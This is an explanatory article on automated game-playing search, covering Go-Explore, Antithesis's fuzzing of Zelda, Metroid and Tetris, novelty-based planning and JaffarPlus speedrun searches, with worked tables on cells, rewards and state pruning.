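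Someone who knows the game can define more useful cells. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers defined a cell by the explorer's position on a grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares, the room, the level, and the rooms where he found the keys he is carrying. Standing at a door with a key is then a different cell from standing there without one, so the search keeps a savestate of each. For Pitfall!, a jungle game with 255 rooms, they used only position and room. They wrote small programs to extract these facts from the screen, though they could have read them from RAM.

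**Choosing a cell.** The program picks cells at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. In the later paper, the basic weight is

W = 1 / √(C + 1)

where C is the number of bursts of exploration that have passed through the cell. A cell that 3 bursts have visited has a weight of 0.5, and one that 99 have visited has a weight of 0.1. No cell's weight ever reaches 0, so the search can still return to any of them.

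For Montezuma's Revenge with position cells, the program adds 0.1 for each horizontal neighbor it has not yet found, and adds 1 if no other cell at the same place holds more keys. It then divides the total by 10 for every level that the cell lies behind the furthest level reached. Here are three invented cells:

| Cell | Bursts (C) | Missing neighbors | Most keys here | Levels behind | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
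| Well explored | 99 | 0 | No | 0 | 0.1 |
| At the edge of the known area | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.6 |
| The same, one level earlier | 3 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.16 |

The program chooses the edge cell 16 times as often as the well-explored one. Most of that difference comes from the bonus for keys, which the researchers added because they knew that keys open doors.

The program could return to a cell by replaying the stored inputs that led to it. Loading a savestate instead reduced the number of simulated steps by a factor of at least ten.

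**Exploring.** From the savestate, the program takes 100 random actions and holds each for four frames, just under seven seconds in total. Each action has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, so the program holds a button combination for about 20 actions, or 80 frames, on average. This avoids the twitching of Murphy's first search without taking motifs from a person's play. The 2019 program used no neural network in its exploration phase.

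When the program reaches a known cell again, it replaces the saved state if the new one has a higher score, or the same score and a shorter route. This is a lexicographic ordering on score and then route length. In the 2019 version, a replacement also reset some of the counts that influence selection, because the new state might be a better starting point.

The program does not pass the improvement on to later cells. Suppose it has a route through a doorway to a distant room, and then finds a quicker way to the doorway. It can't join the quicker beginning to the old ending, because the enemies may now be in different places and the same button presses might kill the explorer. Each cell beyond the doorway therefore keeps its old route until the search happens to reach it again from the improved state.

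The 2019 results show how much depends on the definition of a cell:

| Game | Cells | Rooms found | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Shrunken picture | 35 | 57,439 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Position, room, level and keys | 238 | 148,220 |
| Pitfall! | Shrunken picture | 22 | 0 |
| Pitfall! | Position and room | 255 | 70,264 |

With picture cells, 57 of 100 runs finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 1.2 billion frames. Those runs took an average of 10.8 hours to finish it on a machine with 22 processor cores, compared with 0.9 hours for runs with position cells. The score of 57,439 overstates what the search achieved, because in 51 of the 57 successful runs the best play exploited a bug that let the explorer stay in a room where valuable gems kept appearing.

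Cells based on the screen image did badly on Pitfall!, probably because many of its rooms look almost the same but require different actions. When Ecoffet and colleagues tried 16 brightness levels instead of eight, the search found up to 30 rooms before the program ran out of memory.

The version that adjusted its own picture cells did better on Pitfall!. Its exploration phase averaged 6,945 points there, slightly above the human average of 6,463, and 24,758 points on Montezuma's Revenge. It found input sequences that beat human scores in all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried, although three games needed more than the usual two billion frames.

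### Newer ways to choose where to return

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) replaces Go-Explore's hand-written rules with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as a language model. The model chooses which state to return to and which new states are interesting enough to keep, so it might recognize a useful discovery that nobody thought to write a rule for. But Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, points out that this search calls the model at every decision, which takes a lot of computation. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) criticizes *Intelligent Go-Explore*'s idea of a "promising" state as ill-defined, and instead has a language model judge states against a world model of the whole problem.

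Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, search without cells. Their program, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), runs many copies of the game at once and estimates how unfamiliar each state is by training one neural network to predict the output of another that never changes. The predictions are poor for screens unlike those it has trained on, so a large error suggests a new place.

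Each copy plays a short burst of mostly repeated random actions. The program then picks the surviving copy with the highest score as the winner, breaking ties in favor of the least familiar state. Copies that have died continue from the winner's savestate. If every copy has died, the program goes back to states from 1 to 20 bursts earlier. Occasionally, it moves all the copies in a group to the winner's state.

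An older planner, Fractal Monte Carlo, also replaced weak copies with clones of successful ones, but it scored only 5,600 on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues thought the score was low partly because the planner started from scratch after each action and kept no lasting record of where it had been. GowU uses its trained network as that record. When Mhammedi and Cohan stopped using the network to select winners, exploration failed.

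GowU's average scores during exploration are well above those of Go-Explore with self-adjusting picture cells:

| Game | Go-Explore, at least 2 billion frames | GowU, 400 to 600 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 98,249 |
| Pitfall! | 6,945 | 54,440 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 5,012 |

GowU had a harder task than Go-Explore in one respect, because its games randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, while Go-Explore explored a deterministic version. But the Pitfall! comparison is hard to interpret, because Mhammedi and Cohan turned off that game's timer during exploration and treated any loss of points as a death.

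Carlson's program, TopoExplore, keeps Go-Explore's cells and adds one bonus. If the visited cells completely surround an unvisited region, the cells along its border get extra weight, since one of them may be next to an entrance. Each attempt from a border cell reduces that cell's share of the bonus. After enough failures, the program treats the region as closed and stops trying to enter it.

In 189 test worlds, TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and Go-Explore in 152. In the worlds where both succeeded, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore took 186,000. The two programs used the same code apart from the bonus, so these results are good evidence that the bonus helps in worlds with enclosed regions. Montezuma's Revenge rarely has such regions. Most of the gaps that the search surrounds within a room are solid walls or platforms, and it surrounded an unvisited room in only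 7 of 100 runs. Over 50 paired runs, the median score was 27,500 with the bonus and 30,000 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Zelda: choosing what to remember

The Antithesis system that played Tetris is a fuzzer, a testing program that feeds software varied, partly random inputs to reach unusual states. For Zelda and Metroid, the engineers themselves chose the memory values that defined the cells. In a 2024 April Fool's post, Antithesis claimed that its system could beat dozens of games, including these two, and insisted that the accompanying video was "100% real".

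In a separate post about its Zelda campaign, Antithesis says its engineers wanted to explore every part of the map roughly equally, because random input from the start would mostly explore the first few screens. They first considered making each screen a cell, but some screens have areas that Link, the player's character, can't walk between. So they divided each screen into 16-by-16-pixel regions.

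Tracking Link's position alone is not enough, because he needs keys for locked doors and bombs to open hidden passages. If the engineers have the search track position and bombs separately, it might save one state where Link is in the right room without bombs and another where he has bombs but is on the far side of the map. If it tracks the combination, it will also look for a state where Link is in that room with bombs, and explore from it.

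Tracking variables in combination multiplies their numbers of values, so two variables with ten values each give 100 things to look for instead of 20. Zelda has about 358 screens and dungeon rooms. Recording whether Link has any bombs doubles that to 716 cells, and doing the same for keys doubles it again to 1,432. Recording an exact number of bombs from 0 to 8 would raise the total to 3,222 even without keys. More cells mean less exploration of each one in a fixed amount of computing time, so the engineers recorded only whether Link had bombs. Their system also limits the total effort it spends on any one set of values, so a badly chosen combination can't use up the whole search.

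Fighting needed another kind of measure. Some rooms open only after Link has killed every enemy, and the game keeps each enemy's health in memory. The engineers first tried to make the sum of these values as small as possible, but an enemy's value sometimes jumps to 128 when it dies. They switched to adding up every fall in health and ignoring the rises. Here is an invented fight against two enemies with 2 health points each:

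| Event | Enemy A | Enemy B | Sum of health | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Link hits A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Link kills A | 128 | 2 | 130 | 1 |
| Link hits B | 128 | 1 | 129 | 2 |
| Link kills B | 128 | 0 | 128 | 3 |

Killing A looks like a severe setback when measured by the sum. The damage total doesn't count the blow that kills A, but it never falls. It also solves the problem learnfun had with The Karate Kid, where progress meant lowering a number.

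The search spreads its effort evenly over positions, but it shouldn't do the same with damage totals, because a nearly finished fight is more useful than one that has just begun. The engineers had it explore more from the states with the highest totals, which was enough for Link to start clearing rooms.

Zelda resets the enemies' health counters whenever Link enters or leaves a room, so a simple damage count could record the resets as hits. It also resets the value that shows whether the "puzzle solved" tune has played, which the engineers used to detect secrets. They added a way to check whether one event had happened since another, so the search could keep track of facts the game had erased.

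Link's sword can hit enemies at a distance when he has full health, so full-health states are good places to begin a fight. But if the search kept only those states, it would throw away progress whenever an enemy touched him. The engineers made full health one of the conditions that the search looks for, and the search explored partly from full-health states without rejecting the others.

They also supplied a list of 25 sub-goals, such as getting the Magical Sword or collecting the whistle, the heart container and the Triforce piece from the fifth dungeon. The search spent most of its time on the states with the most sub-goals completed so far.

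Even this left too many possibilities. Players can visit the first eight dungeons in up to 8! = 40,320 orders. If Link finishes each dungeon and takes its item in one visit, three dungeons each depend on an earlier one. Each requirement halves the number of orders, leaving 40,320 / 8 = 5,040. The engineers chose one order by hand, and the search finished the game and found several glitches.

### Metroid: arriving with the missiles

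In Metroid, Antithesis began with cells based only on the position of Samus, the player's character. The search covered a large part of the map but stopped at a red door, and the bombs it needed were on the other side. It sometimes got past the door through a glitch, but never opened it.

When the engineers looked up where Samus had carried at least five missiles, they found essentially only the screen where she first picks them up. The search had fired them soon afterward, partly because missiles kill enemies and partly because it pressed buttons at random. If each burst of random input has a 50% chance of firing a missile, Samus keeps all of them through 20 bursts only about once in a million attempts.

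One possible fix was to add the missile count to the definition of a cell. The search would then try to reach every position with every possible missile count, including five at the door. Suppose the map has 10,000 positions and Samus can carry from 0 to 50 missiles. The search would have 510,000 cells instead of 10,000, and adding 100 possible health values would make it 51 million. The search would need far more memory and have very little time for each cell.

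Another option, rejecting any state with fewer than five missiles once Samus had found them, would be too strict because she might need to use a few on a difficult enemy and could collect more later. Opening the red door also uses missiles, so the search might have to reject the states on the other side, which it was meant to reach.

The engineers instead kept the cells based on position and changed the replacement rule. If the search reaches a known cell with more missiles than before, it keeps the new state, as Go-Explore does when the score is higher. The search still keeps a state without missiles if it has no better one for that cell, so it can explore places that Samus can reach only by using missiles.

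Suppose that two corridor cells lie between the missile room and the door. The table shows the number of missiles in each saved state:

| | Missile room | Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new rule | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a burst from the missile room | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After a burst from Corridor 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After a burst from Corridor 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

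Samus has to get through only one burst at a time without firing. If half the bursts succeed, each step takes about two tries, so 20 steps take about 40 tries, provided the search always picks the right cell to continue from.

### Passing an improvement along

If a search picks cells at random along a route of N cells, it needs about N picks to choose the cell whose improvement it should pass on. It then has to do the same for the next cell, so an improvement takes about N² picks to travel the whole route. For 1,000 cells, that is about a million picks, even if every burst succeeds.

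Antithesis solved this by keeping a graph of which cells lead to which others and how much it takes to get from one to the next. When one cell improves, the search can go directly to the cells that follow it. In the example, this reduces the million picks to about 1,000. Old button presses may still fail from a new state, as Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out, so the search uses the graph only to choose which connections to try and has to play each one again.

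The graph also helps identify which improvements matter. Antithesis gives the example of a simplified Mario level in which the search takes 40 seconds to reach the end, although seven would be enough. The first 27 seconds pass before Mario enters a narrow passage around a wall. Entering the passage sooner lets him reach everything after it sooner, while saving time on a side path doesn't change the final result. The graph has to change as the search runs, because a newly discovered glitch might let Mario go straight through the wall.

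In Metroid, the engineers first used the method to prefer states with more health. Within a few minutes, the search had found healthier states across much more of the map, and it explored faster because Samus survived longer. When they added a preference for more missiles, the search got through the red door and reached the bombs almost at once. They later made it prefer states where the bosses had less health, and it went on to finish the game. Antithesis doesn't explain how the search chooses between a state with more health and one with more missiles.

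Samus also began to wait in places where weak enemies appeared endlessly, killing them to collect health and missiles. Metroid players do this too, but nobody had programmed the search to do it. It follows from the replacement rule, because a state with more missiles counts as better even if Samus hasn't moved.

### How much people had to supply

The Zelda and Metroid accounts come from the company that sells the system. They don't give the number of machines, the processor time or the number of failed runs. They also don't include repeated trials with and without a particular feature, like those Carlson ran for his bonus. The red door is the most convincing case, because the search had been stuck there and got through soon after a single change. But without repeated runs, we can't tell how reliably the change works or how much of the speed came from the graph.

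The search worked out the button presses without a demonstration. The engineers supplied much of the plan, and the amount varied greatly between games:

| Game | What the engineers supplied |
|---|---|
| Gradius | Three memory bytes, which show whether a single-player game is running, whether it is paused and whether the ship is dying |
| Metroid | Position, health, missiles and the health of bosses |
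| Zelda | Position, items, secrets, damage, full health, 25 sub-goals and the order of the dungeons |

Antithesis could use so little information for Gradius because the screen scrolls by itself and a ship that stays alive eventually reaches the end. The engineers started with a complicated set of goals covering weapons, upgrades and the ship's position, then found they could delete them all.

In Metroid, by contrast, they added information when the search got stuck. The map showed where the search had stopped, but they recognized the cause because they knew that red doors need missiles.

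## Which game states can a search safely throw away?

The searches in Zelda and Metroid kept one savestate for each cell and discarded the other states that reached it. Every search has to discard something, because even a single button, pressed or not on each frame, gives 2^30 (about a billion) input sequences over 30 frames, or half a second of play.

Masterjun, a member of TASVideos, estimated how many frames of play a computer could search exhaustively. An NES executes roughly 10,000 instructions per frame, so a processor that executes 2.36 trillion per second could, in principle, run about 236 million frames per second.

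| Computing power | Time | Frames with one button | Frames with two buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast processor | 1 year | 52 | 26 |
| Many supercomputers | 100 years | 80 | 40 |
| Every atom in the universe | Until the heat death of the universe | 654 | 327 |

Each extra frame doubles the work, so three years on the fast processor would cover 54 frames instead of 52. These figures are too high because they ignore the time emulation takes. At 500 microseconds per frame, the speed Murphy gave for his emulator, one thread would cover 35 frames in a year.

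For a short trick, a person can shrink the search by ruling out most inputs beforehand. TASVideos' *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals* shows how to find a wall jump in Super Mario Bros., in which Mario jumps a second time off the side of a wall. Mario holds Left and B from the start, and the script varies only three things:

- when he first presses A (frames 18 to 32)
- how long he holds it (18 to 30 frames)
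- when he presses it again (frames 59 to 62)

These ranges allow 15 × 13 × 4 = 780 combinations, and the script keeps the one that takes Mario highest, according to the byte at 0x0CE. Three unrestricted buttons would give 2^270 sequences over the same 90 frames. But to set the ranges, the player has to know roughly what the trick looks like. A search without that knowledge has to decide which game states to discard as it goes.

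### Merging duplicates

Different input sequences often lead to the same state. Because the emulator is deterministic, any inputs that follow will have the same effect after either sequence, so the search needs to continue from only one of them. Playfun's cache used the same fact to avoid emulating a frame twice.

Suppose a character moves one pixel on each frame while the player holds Right, and otherwise stands still. After 30 frames there are about a billion possible input sequences, but the character's position depends only on how many frames the player held Right. If nothing else in the game depends on the inputs, there are only 31 different states. A search that merges duplicates after every frame tries two inputs from 1 state, then from 2 states, and so on up to 30, for a total of 930 simulated frames.

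Merging identical states helps more in some games than in others. The Atari has 18 possible actions, but in most games some of them have the same effect at least some of the time. The tree search in *The Arcade Learning Environment* therefore compared the states that different actions produced and kept one copy of each distinct state, which let it look further ahead.

In *PuzzleJAX* (2025), a benchmark built from small puzzle games, breadth-first search completely solved half of a selected set of the games. Breadth-first search examines every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on. It did poorly on games such as Zen Puzzle Garden, where the player can change any cell of the grid. One object on a five-by-five board has 25 possible positions, but 25 cells that can each be on or off have 2^25 arrangements, or about 34 million. Merging duplicate states doesn't reduce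 that number, because every arrangement is different.

On a console, comparing the whole memory would miss many useful matches, because two states may differ only in their sound data. Search tools therefore often compare a hash, which is a number calculated from selected bytes, and treat states with the same hash as duplicates. Let h(s) be the selected bytes of state s. Merging is safe if, whenever h(s) = h(s′),

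h(f(s, a)) = h(f(s′, a)) for every input a

and the selected bytes include everything that determines success. The two states will then continue to match in every way that matters, whatever the player does.

A search that compares states by a hash of Mario's position alone can discard a state it needs. At the edge of a pit, Mario might be standing still or running at full speed, and only a running jump will clear the pit. If the search reaches the edge first with Mario standing still, it will discard the running state as a duplicate. Including his speed in the hash prevents this but leaves more states to search.

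*astar for recformer* describes a game planner whose first hash included every moving object and its velocity. The later hash used only the player's position, which was faster but gave up the guarantee of finding the best path.

### Keeping only what is new

Iterated Width, or IW, discards far more. In its simplest form, IW(1), the search keeps a state only if some byte holds a value that it hasn't held before. Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner (2015), in *Classical Planning with Simulators*, used it to play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of RAM:

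1. Start from the current state and record the value of every byte.
2. Take the oldest state that the search has not yet continued from, and try every action.
3. Keep each resulting state if at least one byte has a new value, and record its values. Discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the states or the computing budget run out.
5. Find the path with the most reward, play its first action and start a new search from there.

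With 128 bytes of memory and 256 possible values per byte, IW(1) can keep at most 32,768 states. Trying 18 actions from each generates at most 589,824 states. A full search tree passes that number at the fifth action. On the NES, with 2,048 bytes and 256 inputs, the limit would be about 134 million.

IW(1) looks at each byte separately, so it can discard an important combination of values. Suppose a corridor has five squares, numbered 0 to 4, with a key on square 0 and a locked door on square 4. The character starts on square 2, and the game stores only the position and whether the character has the key:

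| State reached | What is new | IW(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1, no key | Square 1 | Keeps it |
| Square 3, no key | Square 3 | Keeps it |
| Square 0, with key | Square 0 and the key | Keeps it |
| Square 4, no key | Square 4 | Keeps it |
| Square 1, with key | Only the combination | Discards it |

The search finds the key and the door but never carries the key to the door. Antithesis's engineers had the same problem with Link's position and his bombs. IW(2) would solve this problem by keeping any state with a new pair of values, but on the Atari this raises the maximum number of generated states to about 19 billion. In preliminary tests, IW(2) didn't appear to improve much on ordinary breadth-first search.

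In a real game, the state on square 1 with the key might survive by luck, because a new value in any byte is enough to keep a state. The search can therefore waste effort on states that are new only in an irrelevant byte. A frame counter, for example, takes a new value at each step until it wraps around, so the first state generated at each step counts as new even if the player has done nothing useful.

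A search can throw away this much and still solve many planning problems, because they don't depend on complicated combinations. Lipovetzky and Geffner had earlier tested IW on 37,921 problems with a single goal each. IW(1) solved 37% of them and IW(2) solved another 51.3%.

The Atari experiment covered 54 games, with ten runs of each. The search could simulate up to 150,000 new frames before each action, and each action lasted five frames. The researchers compared IW(1) with breadth-first search and with UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. They also tested 2BFS, which discards no states for lacking novelty. It alternates between continuing from the most novel state and continuing from the one with the most reward. These are some of the average scores:

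| Game | Breadth-first | UCT | IW(1) | 2BFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Seaquest | 288 | 5,132 | 14,272 | 6,138 |
| Breakout | 1 | 364 | 384 | 772 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 | 22,336 | 21,695 | 18,927 |
| Crazy Climber | 37,110 | 98,172 | 36,160 | 36,940 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 540 |

IW(1) beat UCT in 31 games and lost in 19. Breadth-first search used up its budget about 20 frames ahead, while IW(1) and 2BFS normally reached states 350 to 1,500 frames ahead. Looking far ahead matters in Freeway, where a chicken earns a point only after walking up across ten lanes of traffic, which takes at least 240 frames. Random play moves the chicken up and down about equally often, so UCT never got it across.

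The comparison with UCT isn't perfectly even, because the researchers took UCT's scores from an earlier paper in which it could choose a new action on every frame. When they limited UCT to one action every five frames, its scores fell by up to half in games where it had done very well, and it didn't appear to improve in Freeway. IW(1) was far from playing in real time, taking an average of 25 seconds to choose each action in Seaquest. Like playfun, the planners did little to avoid losing lives until only one was left.

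Several later versions changed what the search reads or how it decides what is new:

- Shleyfman, Tuisov and Domshlak, in *Blind Search for Atari-Like Online Planning Revisited*, extended the novelty test to take rewards into account.
- Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, used the screen instead of RAM. Their search follows one path at a time, and it achieved scores comparable to those of people and learning programs in almost real time.
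- *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019) added a neural network to guide the search.

When a search follows one path at a time, the first path to reach a value may be a long detour. Bandres and colleagues therefore included the number of steps needed to reach a value in their definition of novelty. But in *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark* (2021), the original definition was competitive and sometimes did better.

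### Keeping only the best

A search can also rank the states at each step and keep a fixed number of the best. Crem's *Automated generation of Manic Miner speedrun/walkthrough* describes a simple version for a platform game on the ZX Spectrum, a 1980s home computer. On every frame, the program tries every possible input from each saved state, merges duplicates, scores the results and keeps the best N. The work per frame therefore stays about the same however long the level is.

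The danger is that a good route may look bad at first. In this invented level, the score is the character's distance to the right of the start, and the door at 30 is locked:

| Time | Run right | Run right, stopping for coins | Fetch the key on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 8 | −10 |
| 2 seconds | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| 4 seconds | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 seconds | 30 | 30 | 30 |
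| 6 seconds | 30 | 30 | 40 |

If the search keeps only two states, it discards the route to the key after one second and never gets through the door. Keeping three would be enough here, but in a real game thousands of slight variations on running right might all rank above the route to the key.

Crem's scoring is designed to keep the saved states varied. Each item that the hero, Willy, collects adds 1 to the score, and reaching a position that the search hasn't seen before adds 0.9. If several states on the same frame have Willy in the same position, the second loses 0.01, the third loses 0.02, and so on. Without these adjustments, the search would fill up with states that have Willy in the same place and differ only in how far various platforms have crumbled.

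The adjustments also tended to make the search avoid crumbling platforms, even though the fastest route might need one. Willy has to stand on a crumbling platform for eight frames before he falls through it, and the scoring penalizes him for staying in one position. The search still completed the first level in 565 frames, with a score that Crem believed nobody could improve. Another forum member confirmed that Crem's early scores matched the highest that players had reported.

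### Searching Arkanoid without the emulator

In Arkanoid, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against blocks. A program generated every input in Chef Stef's tool-assisted speedrun on TASVideos, which finishes all 36 levels of the NES version in 11:12.57, about 73 seconds faster than Baxter's 2007 run.

Chef Stef's first program controlled the BizHawk emulator and tested thousands of paths per hour, but the search needed billions. So he disassembled the game and rewrote its rules in C++, leaving out the graphics and sound. To check the new version, he fed it the inputs from Baxter's run and fixed every difference from the emulator's memory until the whole run played correctly. The search then took about a year on six processor cores.

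The search could cover so much because the player's choices in Arkanoid matter only once or twice a second. Most of the time, the ball is in flight and moving the paddle doesn't affect what happens next. The program runs the game until the next decision, saves a state for each possible outcome and adds those states to a queue.

| Decision | Options to try, at most |
|---|---|
| Launch the ball | 48 positions × 100 delays = 4,800 |
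| Make a block release the right power-up | 48 |
| Choose when to catch the power-up | 10 |
| Bounce the ball off the paddle | 12 |
| Choose the gate where an enemy enters | 3 |
| Affect the random movement of a trapped enemy | 49 |

Much of the reduction in the search comes from merging equivalent choices. For example, an enemy comes through the left gate if the paddle is in the left half of the screen, and through the right gate otherwise. The program needs to try only one position for each gate, plus the option of ignoring the enemy. Chef Stef estimates that a ten-second level has about 10^15 possible plays counted this way. Trying all 256 inputs on each of its 600 frames would give 2^4800 plays.

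The program also drops any branch that loses a ball, which the goals of the run forbid, or that takes longer than the best known solution. Neither rule can discard a faster solution that meets the goals. But some levels were still too complicated, so Chef Stef added riskier rules. One drops an attempt that is far behind the old run, such as 20 blocks behind with three seconds left.

He groups his results by how certain they are. He lists six levels as fully searched, including levels 8 and 26, where Baxter's times were the best possible. Another 11 depend on assumptions that are unlikely to be wrong. The result for level 6, for instance, is optimal unless some solution breaks 18 blocks in the last 88 frames. The remaining levels are less certain. For level 4, he assumed that launching the ball immediately was best, because testing the other delays would have taken years. His list also puts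 level 21 in both the first and last groups and omits level 35, which is probably a typing error.

A search that keeps only the fastest way to finish each level can discard a solution that saves more time later. In Arkanoid, the hundreds digit of the score affects the game's random numbers, so it can change what happens in later levels. The final run is 7 frames slower than necessary on level 16 and 5 frames slower on level 29, because the resulting scores save more time later in the run.

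Chef Stef also excluded glitches from the search when he encoded the rules. He assumed that menus and loading screens held no useful tricks, and he left out anything that would need a part of the console he hadn't rewritten. His version matches the original game along Baxter's run, but the original might respond differently to inputs that Baxter never tried. The final inputs finish the game in an emulator, so the solution works, but a faster one that uses a glitch could still exist.

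### JaffarPlus

Sergio Martin, who posts on TASVideos as eien86, built JaffarPlus, a more general search tool than its predecessor, *Jaffar*, which played the DOS version of Prince of Persia. Martin credits Crem with the original idea for *Jaffar*. Users of *Jaffar* supply a savestate and a script of rules, and set how much memory the saved states may occupy and how many recent frames the program should check for duplicates.

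JaffarPlus works with several consoles, including the NES. For each game, a user chooses which parts of memory go into the hash, then writes rules that reward or reject states. A setup for a simple platform level might look like this:

- **Hash:** the character's position, speed and keys, and the positions of nearby enemies
- **Reward:** distance traveled to the right
- **Extra reward:** 100 points for holding the key
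- **Failure:** the number of lives falls
- **Success:** the character reaches the exit

In the earlier example, the extra reward would stop the search from discarding the route to the key, but only if the search had kept that route until the character picked up the key. Someone who knows the game has to spot such problems. In the forum post announcing the public release, eien86 warned that the documentation was scant and new users would face a steep learning curve.

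In *Submission #7134*, a Prince of Persia run, eien86 (2021) counted about 818 billion re-records and described the level 1 route as proven optimal. The search considered only movements along a route that players had already worked out, so the proof shouldn't extend to other routes. According to TASVideos' *Major Revision*, a search bot helped cut the run for the NES version from 58,659 frames to 55,293, saving 56 seconds.

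More recent JaffarPlus runs show how people and the program divide the work. *Submission #9882* (eien86, 2025) reduced the record for Metroid from 7:57.38 to 7:52.69, or by about 282 frames. A player's new trick with a door had already saved 293 frames, and the search preserved most of that gain without adding to it. The hard part was the climb that followed, where changes in the random numbers and in the game's slowdown could easily cancel the gain. Eien86 had the program stay close to the old run and save a frame wherever it could. After weeks of work, the new climb was a few frames faster than the old one. But apart from the time saved by the door trick, the whole run was only level with the old one when it reached the last fight, where it lost a few frames.

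In the fighting game Kung Fu, a search that ranked states by how quickly they ended a boss fight would have discarded the better ones. *Submission #10077* (eien86, 2025) describes two boss fights that take a few frames longer than before but leave the hero with less health. The bonus screen counts up the remaining health, so it finishes sooner. The changes saved 11 frames in one level and 22 in another, and cut the record from 3:41.14 to 3:40.570.

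Eien86 made a similar mistake in a contest for the highest score in five minutes of Pac-Man Championship Edition. He explains in *Submission #10252* (2026) that he had set JaffarPlus to pursue score alone, and it lost to entries made by people. The program chased ghosts for immediate points, but eating pellets early speeds up the game and brings more valuable fruit later. When he gave extra value to pellets and fruit, the search passed 750,000 points.

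That search ran for almost 30 days on a 192-core machine and tried about 9 trillion states, keeping around 142 million in memory. (The submission translates the count as "9 quadrillion", but the running time and speed fit trillions.) It used about $200 of electricity. WarHippy, one of the contest's players, then found oversights in the route and raised the score to 772,900 by reworking much of it, partly with strategies that another player, Twisted_Eye, had discovered. Despite its scale, the search had discarded or never reached states that led to a better result.

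Unlike Chef Stef's program, JaffarPlus runs the original game code in an emulator, so glitches remain possible. *Submission #10251* (eien86, 2026) reports that while JaffarPlus was searching for a fast way to score 100,000 points in Pinball, it triggered a glitch that added all 100,000 at once.

People have also used search tools on Super Mario 64, a much larger Nintendo 64 game. One TASVideos member counted 14 buttons on the controller, which gives 16,384 combinations per frame even without the analog stick. A program called Scattershot searches for faster movement in the game. One player wrote on the TASVideos forum that it had "absolutely rolled" makers of tool-assisted speedruns in a level called Whomp's Fortress, but the post gives no times.

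Published records show only the searches that succeeded. Eien86's TASVideos page also lists delayed projects, including runs of Mega Man, Ninja Gaiden III and Street Fighter 2010. Metroid is still on the list, with a note that it needed more research into how to "sensibly reduce the exploration space".

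## How does the choice of reward change what the search finds?

Eien86's Pac-Man search did better once he gave extra value to pellets and fruit, with no change to the search program. Antithesis's work on the NES version of Tetris shows the effect of the reward in more detail, because the company returned to the game several times over the years and changed the inputs, the search and the reward.

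### Tetris: from a few lines to level 41

The Tetris level normally rises by one after every ten cleared lines, which makes the pieces fall faster. In the first version that Antithesis describes, the program pressed almost random buttons, measured the layout of the board on every frame and tried to explore many different layouts. The pieces landed almost anywhere, so the program never cleared more than a few lines. Because the inputs were so poor, this result is weak evidence about whether the board measures were any good.

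In 2020, an engineer made the inputs more like a person's. For each piece, the program chose a rotation, moved the piece to a column and pressed Down until it landed. He also wrote an objective function that favored a low stack, pieces that landed far down the board, and few holes, which are empty squares trapped under or between pieces. The program calculated this function once per piece instead of once per frame. The search kept the best board it had found for each cell, which was defined by the number of pieces so far and the column of the last one. The search stalled at around level 15.

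Two colleagues then linked the cells in a graph, like the one used for Metroid, and searched for the path with the highest total reward to each cell. An overnight run with the same objective function reached level 41, so the reward alone had not caused the stall at level 15. Pieces start to fall one row per frame at level 29, which people had long thought no one could survive.

By 2025, players had gone much further, and the engineer now wanted to reach the maximum score of 999,999 and see the level counter roll over from 255 to 0, which players call "rebirth". The game's largest bonus comes from clearing four lines with a single piece. Only the straight I-piece can do that, and the player first has to fill four rows except for a one-column gap, or well. The engineer added a readiness score of 0, 1, 5, 14 or 30 for wells from zero to four rows deep. He used running totals of the squares 1,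 4, 9 and 16 because deeper wells are harder to rebuild.

Later runs reached 999,999. This can't be attributed to the readiness score alone, because the engineer also let the program slide pieces sideways under overhangs and turn off the display of the next piece, which helps avoid some glitches.

### What the final formula rewards

The finished objective function was

score = −(L + 50)·B² + 10·D + 30·C + 50·R + S

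where L is the level, B the number of trapped holes, D the total depth at which all the pieces so far have landed, C the number of cleared lines, R the readiness score and S the score on the screen. At level 10, the multiplier for holes is 60:

| Change to the board at level 10 | Calculation | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| First trapped hole | −60 × 1 | −60 |
| Second trapped hole | −60 × (4 − 1) | −180 |
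| Third trapped hole | −60 × (9 − 4) | −300 |
| Well deepened from three rows to four | 50 × (30 − 14) | +800 |
| One more cleared line, apart from the game's own points | 30 × 1 | +30 |

A board with one hole could therefore gain two more and still score higher if that completed the well, because 800 is more than 180 + 300. At level 200, the same two holes would subtract 2,000 points, so the formula penalizes holes more heavily as the game goes on. The level appears only in the penalty for holes, so moving up a level never raises the objective directly.

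Once the score on the screen sticks at 999,999, the formula usually penalizes clearing four lines. The clear usually uses up the well, which lowers the formula's total by 50 × 30 = 1,500 points, while the four lines add only 120. Before the score sticks, the game's bonus helps make up the difference. The I-piece's landing depth adds at most about 200 points if D counts rows, so the net loss is more than 1,000 points. Antithesis ran a second objective without the readiness score alongside this one, because some glitchy stretches require the player to clear one line at a time. The second objective probably also helped after the score had stuck.

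### The stall at level 160

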